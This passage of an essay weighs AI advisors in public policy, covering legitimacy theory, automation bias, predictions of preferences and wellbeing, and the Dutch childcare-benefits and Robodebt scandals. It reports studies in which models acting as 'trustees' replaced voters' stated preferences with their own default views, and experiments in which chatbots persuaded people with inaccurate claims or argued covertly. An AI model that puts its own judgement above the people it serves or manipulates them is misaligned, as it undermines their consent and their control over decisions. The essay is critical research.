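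There is also a reason to respect the vote even if nobody is wrong. A surgeon who was certain you would agree to an operation would still have to ask you, because your consent changes what she is allowed to do. Lazar thinks democratic authorisation works similarly. *Public conception of political authority* likewise distinguishes officials who act "in our name" from those who merely act "for us". When officials act in citizens' name, their rules reflect the citizens' perspective, and the citizens share responsibility for them. If the ministry overrules the vote, it may benefit the residents, but they will not have made the decision themselves.

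This reason would also apply if the advisor perfectly predicted votes instead of wellbeing. In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), a computer interviews a single citizen and decides who should run the country. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, discuss the story alongside real AI tools that summarise what a population thinks. They argue that the public has no single will for such a tool to discover, because preferences depend partly on the setting in which people form them. They want these tools to help people reflect and find common ground, and warn against treating the results as binding decisions.

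### Does it matter that officials decide?

Defenders of AI advisors can reply that real advisors don't overrule anyone. An accountable official makes every decision, so advice raises no new problem of legitimacy. This defence depends on three assumptions:

- Officials can reject the advice.
- They reject it when they should.
- The public can examine the reasons for the decision.

Danaher challenges the assumption that officials can reject the advice. His term *algocracy* means a system of government organised around algorithms, including algorithms that only collect and arrange information for human decision makers. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part and understand what is happening, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

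He illustrates this with Amazon warehouses where an algorithm stores goods wherever there is free space. This saves time, and the workers understand its purpose, but they can't find anything without the algorithm. The same could happen in a ministry if each new advisor relied on the outputs of earlier ones until nobody could work out how the budget had been decided. Officials would still have the legal power to reject a recommendation, but they would not know enough to judge when to use it. Lack of time can have the same effect. An official who has ten hours a week to review 200 recommendations can give each one only three minutes.

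Danaher doubts that human review is enough. If no one can interpret a system, reviewers can't assess its reasoning, and if only specialists can interpret it, power shifts to them. He also considers giving every citizen a personal AI assistant to explain the government's algorithms. Chatbots have made this much more practical since he wrote, but citizens would still depend on whoever built the assistant. Danaher still thinks algorithms can improve services such as tax collection and may sometimes be less biased than officials, so governments have to weigh the loss of understanding against these benefits.

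The form of the advice affects how serious the threat is. A minister who can see the numbers behind the WELLBY totals can work out how long the effect of therapy must last for the programme to keep the highest total, and ask for evidence that it does. If a language model recommended therapy without those numbers, she would have much less to question.

### Do officials reject advice when they should?

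*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite good evidence against it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it was attributed to an algorithm than when it was attributed to an expert.

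The second experiment, with 904 participants, confirmed this but found another bias. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed no automation bias, and stereotypes had no detectable effect on which advice they followed. But the experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination, so civil servants might be less careful at other times. The experiments also compared trust in algorithms with trust in experts, which doesn't show whether people trusted either the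 right amount.

*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock system for predictive policing. It varied whether the system's recommendations matched the officers' professional intuition and whether they came with explanations. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition, and the explanations had no effect on their trust. People who respond this way will reject some bad advice, but also good advice when their intuition is wrong. A minister who already favoured therapy might accept a wellbeing estimate that supported it, while one who favoured the rebate might look for faults in the same estimate.

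A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, also gives reason for caution. A judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendations in some cases and not in others. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge, so following it more closely would not have helped.

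None of these studies involved officials choosing between public programmes. The experiments by Fisher and colleagues come closer. Their participants, who were not officials, moved their budgets towards a slanted model's priorities, largely without noticing. Together, the results suggest that officials do not blindly obey algorithms, but they don't show that officials reject advice when they should. The police study suggests that officials' existing opinions strongly influence which advice they reject.

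### Can the public examine the reasons?

Lazar argues that people who govern must use their power for good ends, in the right way, and with the right to do so. His *publicity requirement* adds that any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those who govern meet the last two conditions. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables but keeps no record of the choice. When a constable orders someone to pick up litter, neither can show that the order is authorized. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

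Officials owe these explanations mainly to the public as a whole, so explaining a decision only to the people it affects is not enough. Lazar holds that citizens need to know what rules and evidence the system used, whether small changes would have altered the result, and who authorised each important choice. They do not need to understand every calculation inside an AI model. In the therapy example, the ministry would have to publish the surveys and trials behind its estimates and the switching value for how long the effect lasts. It would also have to say who decided to count every point of life satisfaction equally.

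That last kind of choice is easy to miss when it is built into a model. Engel and his colleagues gave four language models three versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. All four models were more willing than human participants to sacrifice the one person by pulling a lever to divert the trolley. Anthropic's Claude was very reluctant to save five people by pushing someone off a bridge or letting a patient die, while the other three models were quite willing. As in the experiment on social budgets, the choice of model could bring in priorities that no voter had chosen.

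Critics of Lazar's view point out that people often prefer accuracy to explanation. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors understand better. Lazar replies that researchers can test treatments in trials, and that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. Governments often use algorithms where neither condition holds. The therapy programme is a mixed case. A trial can measure its effect, but no trial can show that the ministry should rank programmes by WELLBYs.

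Chomanski (2022) raises a different objection, which applies to both Danaher and Lazar. He imagines a queen who judges criminal cases but is biased and gets harsher when hungry. She takes on a wise adviser who never explains her opinions, and independent auditors confirm that the queen's verdicts become more accurate. Later, the auditors find that the adviser is even more accurate alone, so the queen defers to her whenever the two disagree. Chomanski thinks people should welcome each of these changes, although the verdicts become harder to explain.

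He also argues that human decisions are less transparent than they seem. In one study, judges said they considered many factors when setting bail, but they mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Lazar accepts that people can't always know an official's private motives, but he thinks institutions can still show what evidence and procedure they used. Chomanski's example is also easier to accept because a defendant is either guilty or not, so auditors have something to check. Auditors could also check the advisor's wellbeing estimates, but not its judgement about how much those estimates should count against a vote.

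Chomanski does not think it is enough that people could understand an algorithm in principle. He compares this to a council that invites everyone to a meeting but holds it somewhere they can reach only by helicopter. Learning how an algorithm works takes time and money, and the people most affected by welfare policies often have the least of both. But he points out that most voters already know little about how governments make decisions, so they may lose less from algorithms than Danaher fears. Other philosophers go further and argue that a government can be legitimate even if ordinary people can't tell that it is.

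Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity undermines legitimacy because it leads officials to violate the public's rights and their own obligations to the public, not because it is wrong in itself. Algorithms don't seem to have such obligations, so Volkov thinks critics need another explanation of why rule by algorithm would be illegitimate. Opaque advice is harder to excuse this way, because the officials who receive it still have obligations. If the minister funds therapy against the residents' wishes, she owes them an explanation beyond the fact that the system recommended it.

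## How well AI systems estimate preferences and interests

Real AI advisors make mistakes, unlike the one in the thought experiment, and their mistakes depend on what they estimate. A model that acts as a delegate predicts what people would say they want, and a survey can show whether it was right. No survey or ballot records the correct answer for a model that acts as a trustee, because it estimates what would be good for people.

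Burke trusted representatives to use their own judgement. James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, also hoped that elected representatives would refine public opinion, but he warned in the *Federalist Papers* that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". A government that asks a model to act as a trustee likewise needs a way to tell good judgement from mere confidence.

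### One model in two roles

Fulay and colleagues compared the two roles using their hundred fictional American voters. The proposals covered ten contested topics, including abortion, immigration and the minimum wage, and five topics on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. Each proposal had a reversed version, so a voter who said yes to one should normally say no to the other.

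In the delegate role, the model predicted each voter's vote. The researchers tried five wordings of the question to make sure that the results did not depend on one phrase. In the trustee role, the model scored how well off each outcome would leave the voter, from 0 to 100. One version of the method used a short-term and a long-term score for each outcome and combined them like this:

U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

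*U* is the total for one outcome, and α is the weight on the short term, between 0 and 1. The trustee votes yes if the total for yes is higher.

Maria, one of the fictional voters, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. Claude Sonnet scored universal healthcare for her at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term. Without it, the scores were 75 and 50. If α is 0.2, the totals are:

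Yes: 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 70 = 67

No: 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 50 = 55

The trustee votes yes. If α is 0.8, the totals are 58 and 70, and it votes no. The vote changes at α = 0.5, so it depends on how much the person who sets α cares about the long term. As a delegate, the same model predicted that Maria would vote no because of her belief in individual responsibility.

The other version of the method used six scores, one for each five-year period over thirty years:

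U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here α works in the opposite direction, so a value near 1 gives the distant future almost full weight. The Treasury's discount rate for wellbeing, 1.5% a year, corresponds to an α of about 0.93. Suppose a proposal would leave a voter at 40 for the first five years, 50 for the next five, 60 for the five after that and 70 from then on. Rejecting it would leave her at 55 throughout. With an α of 0.93, approving the proposal scores 296 and rejecting it scores 277. With an α of 0.5, approving it scores 95 and rejecting it scores 108.

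Fulay and colleagues also asked each model, without mentioning any voter, whether it would support each proposal. They call this answer the model's *default*. On contested topics, the votes moved towards the default when the model acted as a trustee and gave most weight to the long term:

| Model | Delegate votes that matched the default | Long-term trustee votes that matched the default |
|---|---|---|
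| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

GPT-4o supported increasing immigration by default, and its support rose from 66% in the delegate role to 98% in the trustee role. When the wording was reversed, 93% of trustee votes rejected limits on immigration, up from 70% of delegate votes. On some other topics, trustee votes did not move toward the model's default. For example, Claude Sonnet opposed a higher minimum wage by default, but its trustee votes moved slightly away from that position.

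The change of role affected some groups far more than others. On contested topics, the share of Republican votes that matched the models' default rose from 19% to 62%, while the share for Democrats fell from 92% to 86%. The share rose from 54% to 76% for voters with incomes under $50,000 and from 73% to 78% for those with incomes over $100,000. Republican and poorer voters may have been more likely to vote against their own interests. The same pattern would also appear if the models had replaced conservative views with their own, because their defaults on these topics leaned to the left.

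The scoring method makes this worse because it counts only benefits to the voter. Margaret, another fictional Republican, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o gave her scores of 85 and 90 with a universal state pension and 50 and 40 without one, so the trustee votes yes whatever the value of α. As a delegate, the model predicted that she would vote no because she believes in self-reliance. A real Margaret might know that the pension would help her and still think that the government should not provide it, but this trustee would treat her objection as if it were a mistake about her finances.

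### A shift towards evidence or towards the default

On the five topics with expert agreement, most models moved closer to the experts when they acted as trustees. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from about 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as a possible benefit of the trustee role because it could lead to better-informed decisions.

The experiment can't show whether the models weighed the evidence for each voter or just repeated their defaults, because the defaults almost always matched the experts' answers and both approaches would have produced the same votes. The one exception was whether to allow genetically modified food because it is safe, where Claude Sonnet's default was no and the experts' answer was yes. This could have served as a small test, but the published results give a single agreement rate for the default and the experts together. A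 better experiment would use topics on which a model's default is known to be wrong, for example because the evidence changed after its training.

The results for tariffs raise a more basic doubt. Most economists oppose higher tariffs, so a trustee that followed the experts should reject a proposal to raise tariffs and accept one to keep them low. These were the shares of votes that agreed with the experts:

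| Model | Against raising tariffs, delegate | Against raising tariffs, trustee | For low tariffs, delegate | For low tariffs, trustee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 63% | 99% | 85% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku | 57% | 91% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 3% | 81% | 100% |

As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to raise tariffs in 97% of cases, but when asked about keeping them low, it voted for that in every case. For nearly every voter, it also voted both to ban genetically modified food and to allow it. Claude Haiku did the same for most voters. These models seem to have given higher scores to whatever the question proposed. Fulay and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini was not capable enough to produce reliable scores, but even GPT-4o moved slightly away from the experts on one of the two tariff questions. An official can easily check for this problem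 by asking about every option in both directions.

All four models are now several generations old, so current models may well give more consistent scores, but greater consistency would not remove the drift towards defaults. On contested topics, the gap between the two roles was bigger for each company's larger model than for its smaller one.

### Predicting what people would say

Researchers can test a delegate by comparing its predictions with real answers. In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used choices that Brazilian volunteers had made between policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. They trained models on some of the choices and tested them on the rest. The models predicted individual choices better than assuming that people always back the proposals of the candidate closest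 to their politics. This result is useful for an advisor because it suggests that models can pick up some of the ways people disagree with their own side.

A model can do better when it knows more about each person. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy describes work in which Stanford researchers interviewed more than 1,000 people in depth and built a simulation of each one, which answered survey questions with 85% accuracy. The researchers, Park and colleagues (2024), measured that accuracy relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, for example, the simulations would have matched them on about 68% of questions. An advisor that knows only a resident's age, sex and postcode has much less information.

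Accuracy also depends on the form of the question. *Generative AI voting* compared the choices of six language models with those of human voters. The models were consistent with people in simple elections where each voter picks one option, but less accurate on complex ballots with many alternatives, such as participatory budgeting ballots, in which residents choose which local projects to fund. They were also more likely than people to give circular preferences. A conventional machine-learning model trained to predict the votes was more accurate than all six.

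Predictions were more accurate for the collective result than for individuals, partly because individual errors can cancel out. In a town of 1,000 people where 650 prefer the rebate, a model could be wrong about 100 supporters and 100 opponents and still predict exactly 65% support. Errors also did less damage under voting rules designed to share influence fairly, such as the *method of equal shares*, which gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it together.

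More recent models may estimate typical preferences well. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would rather have. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this without any information about the individual whose choice it predicts. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that always picks the more popular life will match 70% of people's choices, while two people picked at random will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

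Errors that go in the same direction don't cancel out, however many people the model covers. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that earlier models reflected the opinions of some groups, such as people over 65 and widowed people, especially poorly. If a model gives pensioners the opinions of younger adults, simulating a million more pensioners will only make the wrong answer look more precise. An advisor can look for such errors by polling a random sample from each important group. For example, if a model predicts that 65% of a town supports a policy, but a good poll of 400 residents finds 55%, with a margin of error of about five points, the advisor should correct the model before using it for towns without a poll.

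An advisor also has to make sure the model is predicting the right thing. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee, 2026) studied how well models predict what people think others would do about the climate. The models captured people's tendency to guess others' views from their own and to underestimate what others would do. These predictions could help a government correct public misunderstandings, but an advisor that reported them as public support would be repeating those misunderstandings.

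### Predicting how satisfied people are

Models estimate wellbeing less accurately than their fluent explanations suggest. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models descriptions of 1,000 people from each of 64 countries, all of whom had reported their life satisfaction in the World Values Survey. Each description included the person's income, health, education, job, country and sense of freedom, and the models were asked to estimate that person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

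Ordinary regression, a standard statistical method, was wrong by 1.37 points on average when fitted to 80% of the survey and tested on the remaining 20%. The language models were wrong by between 1.57 and 1.80 points. The worst model's extra error of 0.43 points is about as large as the effect of unemployment in the British data.

The regression had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on more than 50,000 answers to the same survey, while the language models had no special training for the task. The comparison is still the relevant one for a ministry with good survey data, because regression is cheaper and more accurate. A ministry without such data has more reason to use a language model, but the models were generally least accurate in poorer countries where fewer people use the internet.

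The models' errors were also largest for the least satisfied people, those who scored 4 or below, and rose less at the top of the scale. The models tended to predict scores near the middle. An advisor that relied on these predictions would miss some of the people who most need help from a wellbeing policy.

The models' predictions similarly understated differences between countries. Adjusted for people's circumstances, the survey's national averages ranged from 2.1 points below the United States average to 1.0 above it. In the models' predictions, most countries were within half a point of the United States. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were much more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the predictions reflected little or none of this, even though the descriptions named each person's country.

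For policy, the most serious errors concern the causes of satisfaction. All four models gave too little weight to income and people's sense of freedom, and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three also greatly overestimated the benefit of education. In the survey, income mattered more in less developed countries, but the models gave it about the same weight everywhere. If an advisor used these weights to compare the invented programmes, it would probably overrate therapy by exaggerating the effect of poor health, and it would underrate the rebate by understating the effect of income. Therapy might still be the better programme, but by a smaller margin than the advisor reported.

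Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models relied partly on how similar things sound. To test this, they gave the models fake research papers about absurd habits. One set of papers claimed that driving a laughing car raised life satisfaction and that adopting a family of singing mushrooms lowered it. They then asked about people with habits that fell between these in wording, such as riding a bicycle that told funny stories. Three models' predictions changed smoothly across this range, although no paper had mentioned the habits in between. Claude's predictions changed much less.

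The models' answers about singing mushrooms show how a proposal might get a good score because its description resembles that of a successful policy. For example, a ministry that called a compulsory course for unemployed people a "wellbeing boost" might get a better estimate than one that described what the course involved. The advisor should estimate the effect again from a plain description, and say which trials, if any, support it. The answers don't prove that the models reason badly, because people also generalise from similar cases and there is no correct answer about singing mushrooms.

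Better evidence can improve a model's predictions, but it has side effects. When the researchers told Claude that life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is typically lower than in most other regions, its predictions for four African countries moved closer to the survey results but still didn't match them, and its predictions for countries elsewhere also changed. The models in this study were small or are now old, and current ones may do better. Even if an advisor could predict people's satisfaction accurately, it would still need trials or similar evidence to estimate how a policy would affect that satisfaction.

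### Whether a predicted public has spoken

Accuracy matters more for some uses of predicted preferences than for others. In *AI preference prediction and policy making*, Lim and Savulescu (2026) distinguish between using AI as a source of evidence and using it as part of a decision procedure. A ministry uses a prediction as evidence if it sees that residents would probably object to the therapy programme and then asks them why. It makes predictions part of the procedure if it counts a million predicted votes and funds whichever programme wins.

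Predicting what a group prefers is different from predicting what an individual prefers. A forecast that 65% of residents would choose a rebate can be right even if the model can't predict how a particular resident would vote. The forecast may be enough to warn a minister about public opposition, but not to cast a vote on that resident's behalf.

Finally, they distinguish predicting preferences from inferring values. A model might predict that Asha would choose therapy, or it might infer from her other answers that she thinks the government should help the worst-off first. Values can be more useful when a policy is so new that nobody has an opinion on it. But the model can then misread her values or misjudge what they imply. The more the model relies on its own reasoning about her values, the more it acts as a trustee.

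Lim and Savulescu describe several modest uses. Officials could use a model to screen policies for likely worries and objections, or to double-check their beliefs about what the public would accept.

Critics object that a government that predicts people's views with a model hasn't heard from them. Writing for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, Shane Pereira and Elvin Xing ask how people would feel if a government told them it had used a model to predict their views instead of asking. They point out that someone may support a policy but worry about how officials will carry it out, and that these worries often emerge only from follow-up questions. A prediction of that person's first answer would miss such worries. They also describe an article by the news outlet Axios that presented findings on public trust in doctors and nurses from Aaru, an AI company. The findings turned out to come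 from a simulation rather than a survey of real people.

The uses that Lim and Savulescu describe avoid much of this objection. Officials have always guessed how the public will react, and a better guess takes nothing away from citizens as long as nobody presents it as what citizens actually said. The objection is much stronger when a prediction replaces a vote or a consultation, because even a perfect prediction that people would agree does not mean they have agreed.

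Even harmless uses of simulated public responses could lead to harmful ones. Pereira and Xing worry that organisations will hold fewer interviews and focus groups once they can run these simulations. This would also make the simulations worse, because they need recent answers from real people, both as data and to test their accuracy. A ministry could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which questions it will always put to the public and labelling every predicted figure as a prediction.

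### When the advisor changes people's minds

Asking people directly avoids these problems, but an AI chatbot that explains a policy and then records people's views can change the preferences it is supposed to measure.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people and AI systems tried to change someone's view of a British policy issue in a text conversation. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral conversation, the debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by about 13.

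Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap in persuasiveness but did not close it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, which was about 37 without the limits and about 12 with them.

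The most worrying result for an advisor is that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and they could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up. Residents who change their minds after talking with the advisor and say they learned a lot may therefore not be better informed.

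The effects extended to behaviour in a fourth experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The choice of model may matter too. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive.

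Most of the change in attitudes fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A consultation held straight after a conversation may therefore record positions that most people will soon abandon, yet the policy based on it could last for years.

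Conversations with AI can also change how firmly people hold their views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes experiments in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's opinions on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, and there was no sign that they could increase it. This change might not show up in answers to a yes-or-no question, but it would affect an advisor that gave more weight to strongly held preferences.

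These experiments paid people to discuss a particular issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. Whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the assistant quietly argued against some participants' existing views on it.

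Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved participants' attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved a separate group's attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by roughly 1 percentage point in the covert group, which was not distinguishable from zero, and by 21 points in the open group. Four in ten participants in the covert group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. Those who had more chances to see the arguments were no more persuaded. Participants in the covert group were also slightly more likely to find the assistant biased, and less willing to recommend it.

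This is reassuring about companies that might secretly slant an everyday assistant, but much less so about a government consultation, where people use the chatbot specifically to discuss the subject. Another part of the same study is closer to this situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was told to present it positively to some and in a balanced way to others. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that effect remained three weeks later.

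Shifts of this size could decide the choice between the therapy programme and the rebate. If an advisor argued for therapy to everyone who preferred the rebate, and 21% of them changed sides, support for the rebate would fall from 65% to about 51%. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI. At that rate, support for the rebate would fall to about 34%. These figures suggest that the advisor could reduce a clear majority to a bare one or a minority, though neither is a forecast for this particular choice.

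The advisor could do this without a hidden motive. It might estimate that therapy produces more WELLBYs, persuade many residents by explaining that estimate, and then report that measured wellbeing and public preference both favour therapy. The minister would take these as two independent reasons to fund the programme, but the preference would have come partly from the wellbeing estimate, so an error in the estimate would make both reasons wrong.

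People who learn accurate facts about a policy have good reason to change their minds, so persuasion is not always a fault. To separate the advisor's influence from people's existing views, a ministry could record their preferences before the conversation and ask again several months later. It could also give a random group a short leaflet with the same facts instead of a conversation. If the people who talked to the advisor moved much further towards therapy than those who read the leaflet, the minister should see both results, along with a sample of what the advisor said.

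## What governments' use of algorithms has shown

Governments used algorithms to make decisions about individuals long before they asked AI systems for policy advice. Two of these older systems, one Dutch and one Australian, harmed so many people that official inquiries examined them in detail. AI advisory systems have a much shorter public record, but surveys and experiments give some idea of what people think of them.

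### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government helps working parents pay for childcare. It pays the benefit in advance, based on what parents tell it, and later recovers any overpayment. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority's benefits office used a *risk classification model* to choose which applications staff should check by hand.

Managers originally wanted the model to find applications that probably contained mistakes. According to the parliamentary inquiry *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", Tweede Kamer, 2024), the office then used it to fight fraud as well, and confused mistakes with fraud. A parent who misjudges next year's income, for example, has made a mistake but hasn't committed fraud.

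Senior managers at the tax authority chose this aim under heavy political pressure. On 21 April 2013 a television programme reported that people from Bulgaria were defrauding the benefits system. Four days later, the managers decided to speed up work on the model, which the consultancy Deloitte was helping to develop. Staff finished it, tested it and put it into use over a long weekend.

Staff relied on their experience to choose the warning signs, and nobody tested whether these predicted fraud. The signs included a low income, being a single parent and, for at least part of the period, the applicant's nationality. A 2010 proposal for an earlier scoring system added 10 points for a foreign nationality and 30 for a Nigerian or Dominican one, and subtracted 50 if the applicant had assets. The model the office eventually used kept selecting people with low incomes, single mothers and people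 without Dutch nationality more often than others. Checks can find mistakes only among the people they cover, so repeated checks on one group can seem to confirm that the group is risky.

A high score alone did not take away anyone's benefit. The greatest harm came after a check, when officials applied the law so strictly that a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill could have to repay a whole year's benefit. After years of budget cuts, the prospect of recovering overpayments also gave officials a reason to search harder for fraud, even where there was none.

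The affected parents had complained for years before the scandal became public. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, represented some of them, and in 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and a few members of parliament then uncovered much of the rest. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Later that year the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million and ruled that using nationality in the model was discriminatory.

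The inquiry could not establish how the model had worked. The finance ministry handed over scorecards and some training data, but not the model or the results of its runs. In February 2020, a court in The Hague had already struck down the law behind another Dutch risk-scoring system, SyRI, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the finance ministry's progress report. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. About 14,740 of these parents had not been recognised at a first, quicker review. By then the government had paid out more than €1.7 billion, ministers told the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). The scheme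 may now be overpaying some parents, a question the state secretary addresses in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

These figures count people wronged by the whole benefits system, some of whom may never have had a high score from the model. Nobody can work out how many victims had high scores without the model's results, yet the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) attributes 26,000 wrongful fraud accusations to the algorithm.

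### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was the nickname of an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its algorithm used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. People on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's earnings. But the tax office had only the total that employers reported, often for a whole year. The scheme spread this total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

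A hypothetical worker has no job for the first half of the year and claims benefits honestly. In the second half she earns A$26,000, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims nothing. She owes the government no money. But averaging her pay over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed benefits.

According to the official inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the welfare agency then wrote to the person and asked her to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, or if she confirmed the yearly total without realising how the agency would use it, the system could raise a debt against her, sometimes with a 10% penalty. She might need payslips from five years earlier, although the agency's website had told people to keep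 them for only six months.

Before Robodebt, staff had reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and asked employers for details. The new scheme aimed to review 866,857 cases from three financial years with as little staff time as possible. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters. In early pilots only about 40% of people got in touch, so the agency could have expected to base most debts on averages. By late January 2017 it had done so for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

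Staff at the welfare agency devised Robodebt to save money, in response to a new government's promise to control the budget and reduce debt. Ministers expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of that coming from the scheme itself. The social services minister approved further work on the idea in February 2015, and Cabinet approved the scheme the following month.

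But the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging, and it said the scheme needed no new legislation. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the proposal, and that a second had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

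The ministers kept the power to decide, but the advice they relied on left out how the scheme worked and why it might be illegal. An AI advisor that summarised the same proposal would have left out the same facts, unless it also had the lawyers' warning.

The errors soon became public. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many stories about people who had received plainly wrong debts, including a young man who had taken his own life. The main association of welfare charities wrote to the minister explaining why averaging gave wrong answers. Some tribunal members cancelled debts for the same reason, but the tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the agency carried on. In April 2017 the ombudsman, who had received misleading information, concluded that the system was lawful. Ministers then used his report to answer their critics.

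The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, almost three years after the first wave of complaints. By then, two people had challenged their debts in the Federal Court, and the government's most senior legal adviser had advised that averages could not prove a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion of debts. *Accountability and justice*, which argued for a public inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised debts against about 433,000 people in total.

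Compensation for the harm has taken longer. People received A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Claimants can take a fixed payment, which the administrators expect to make by March 2027, or ask for an individual assessment and wait until at least mid-2028. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each. It also reports that the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings ministers had hoped for.

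The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said that proposals to ministers should include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that officials should record the assumptions behind their savings estimates. It also recommended that the government consult welfare groups before changing the system. Where the government automates decisions, the commission said it should explain the process in plain language, give people a clear way to seek a review and let independent experts examine the algorithm.

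### What the two systems aimed at

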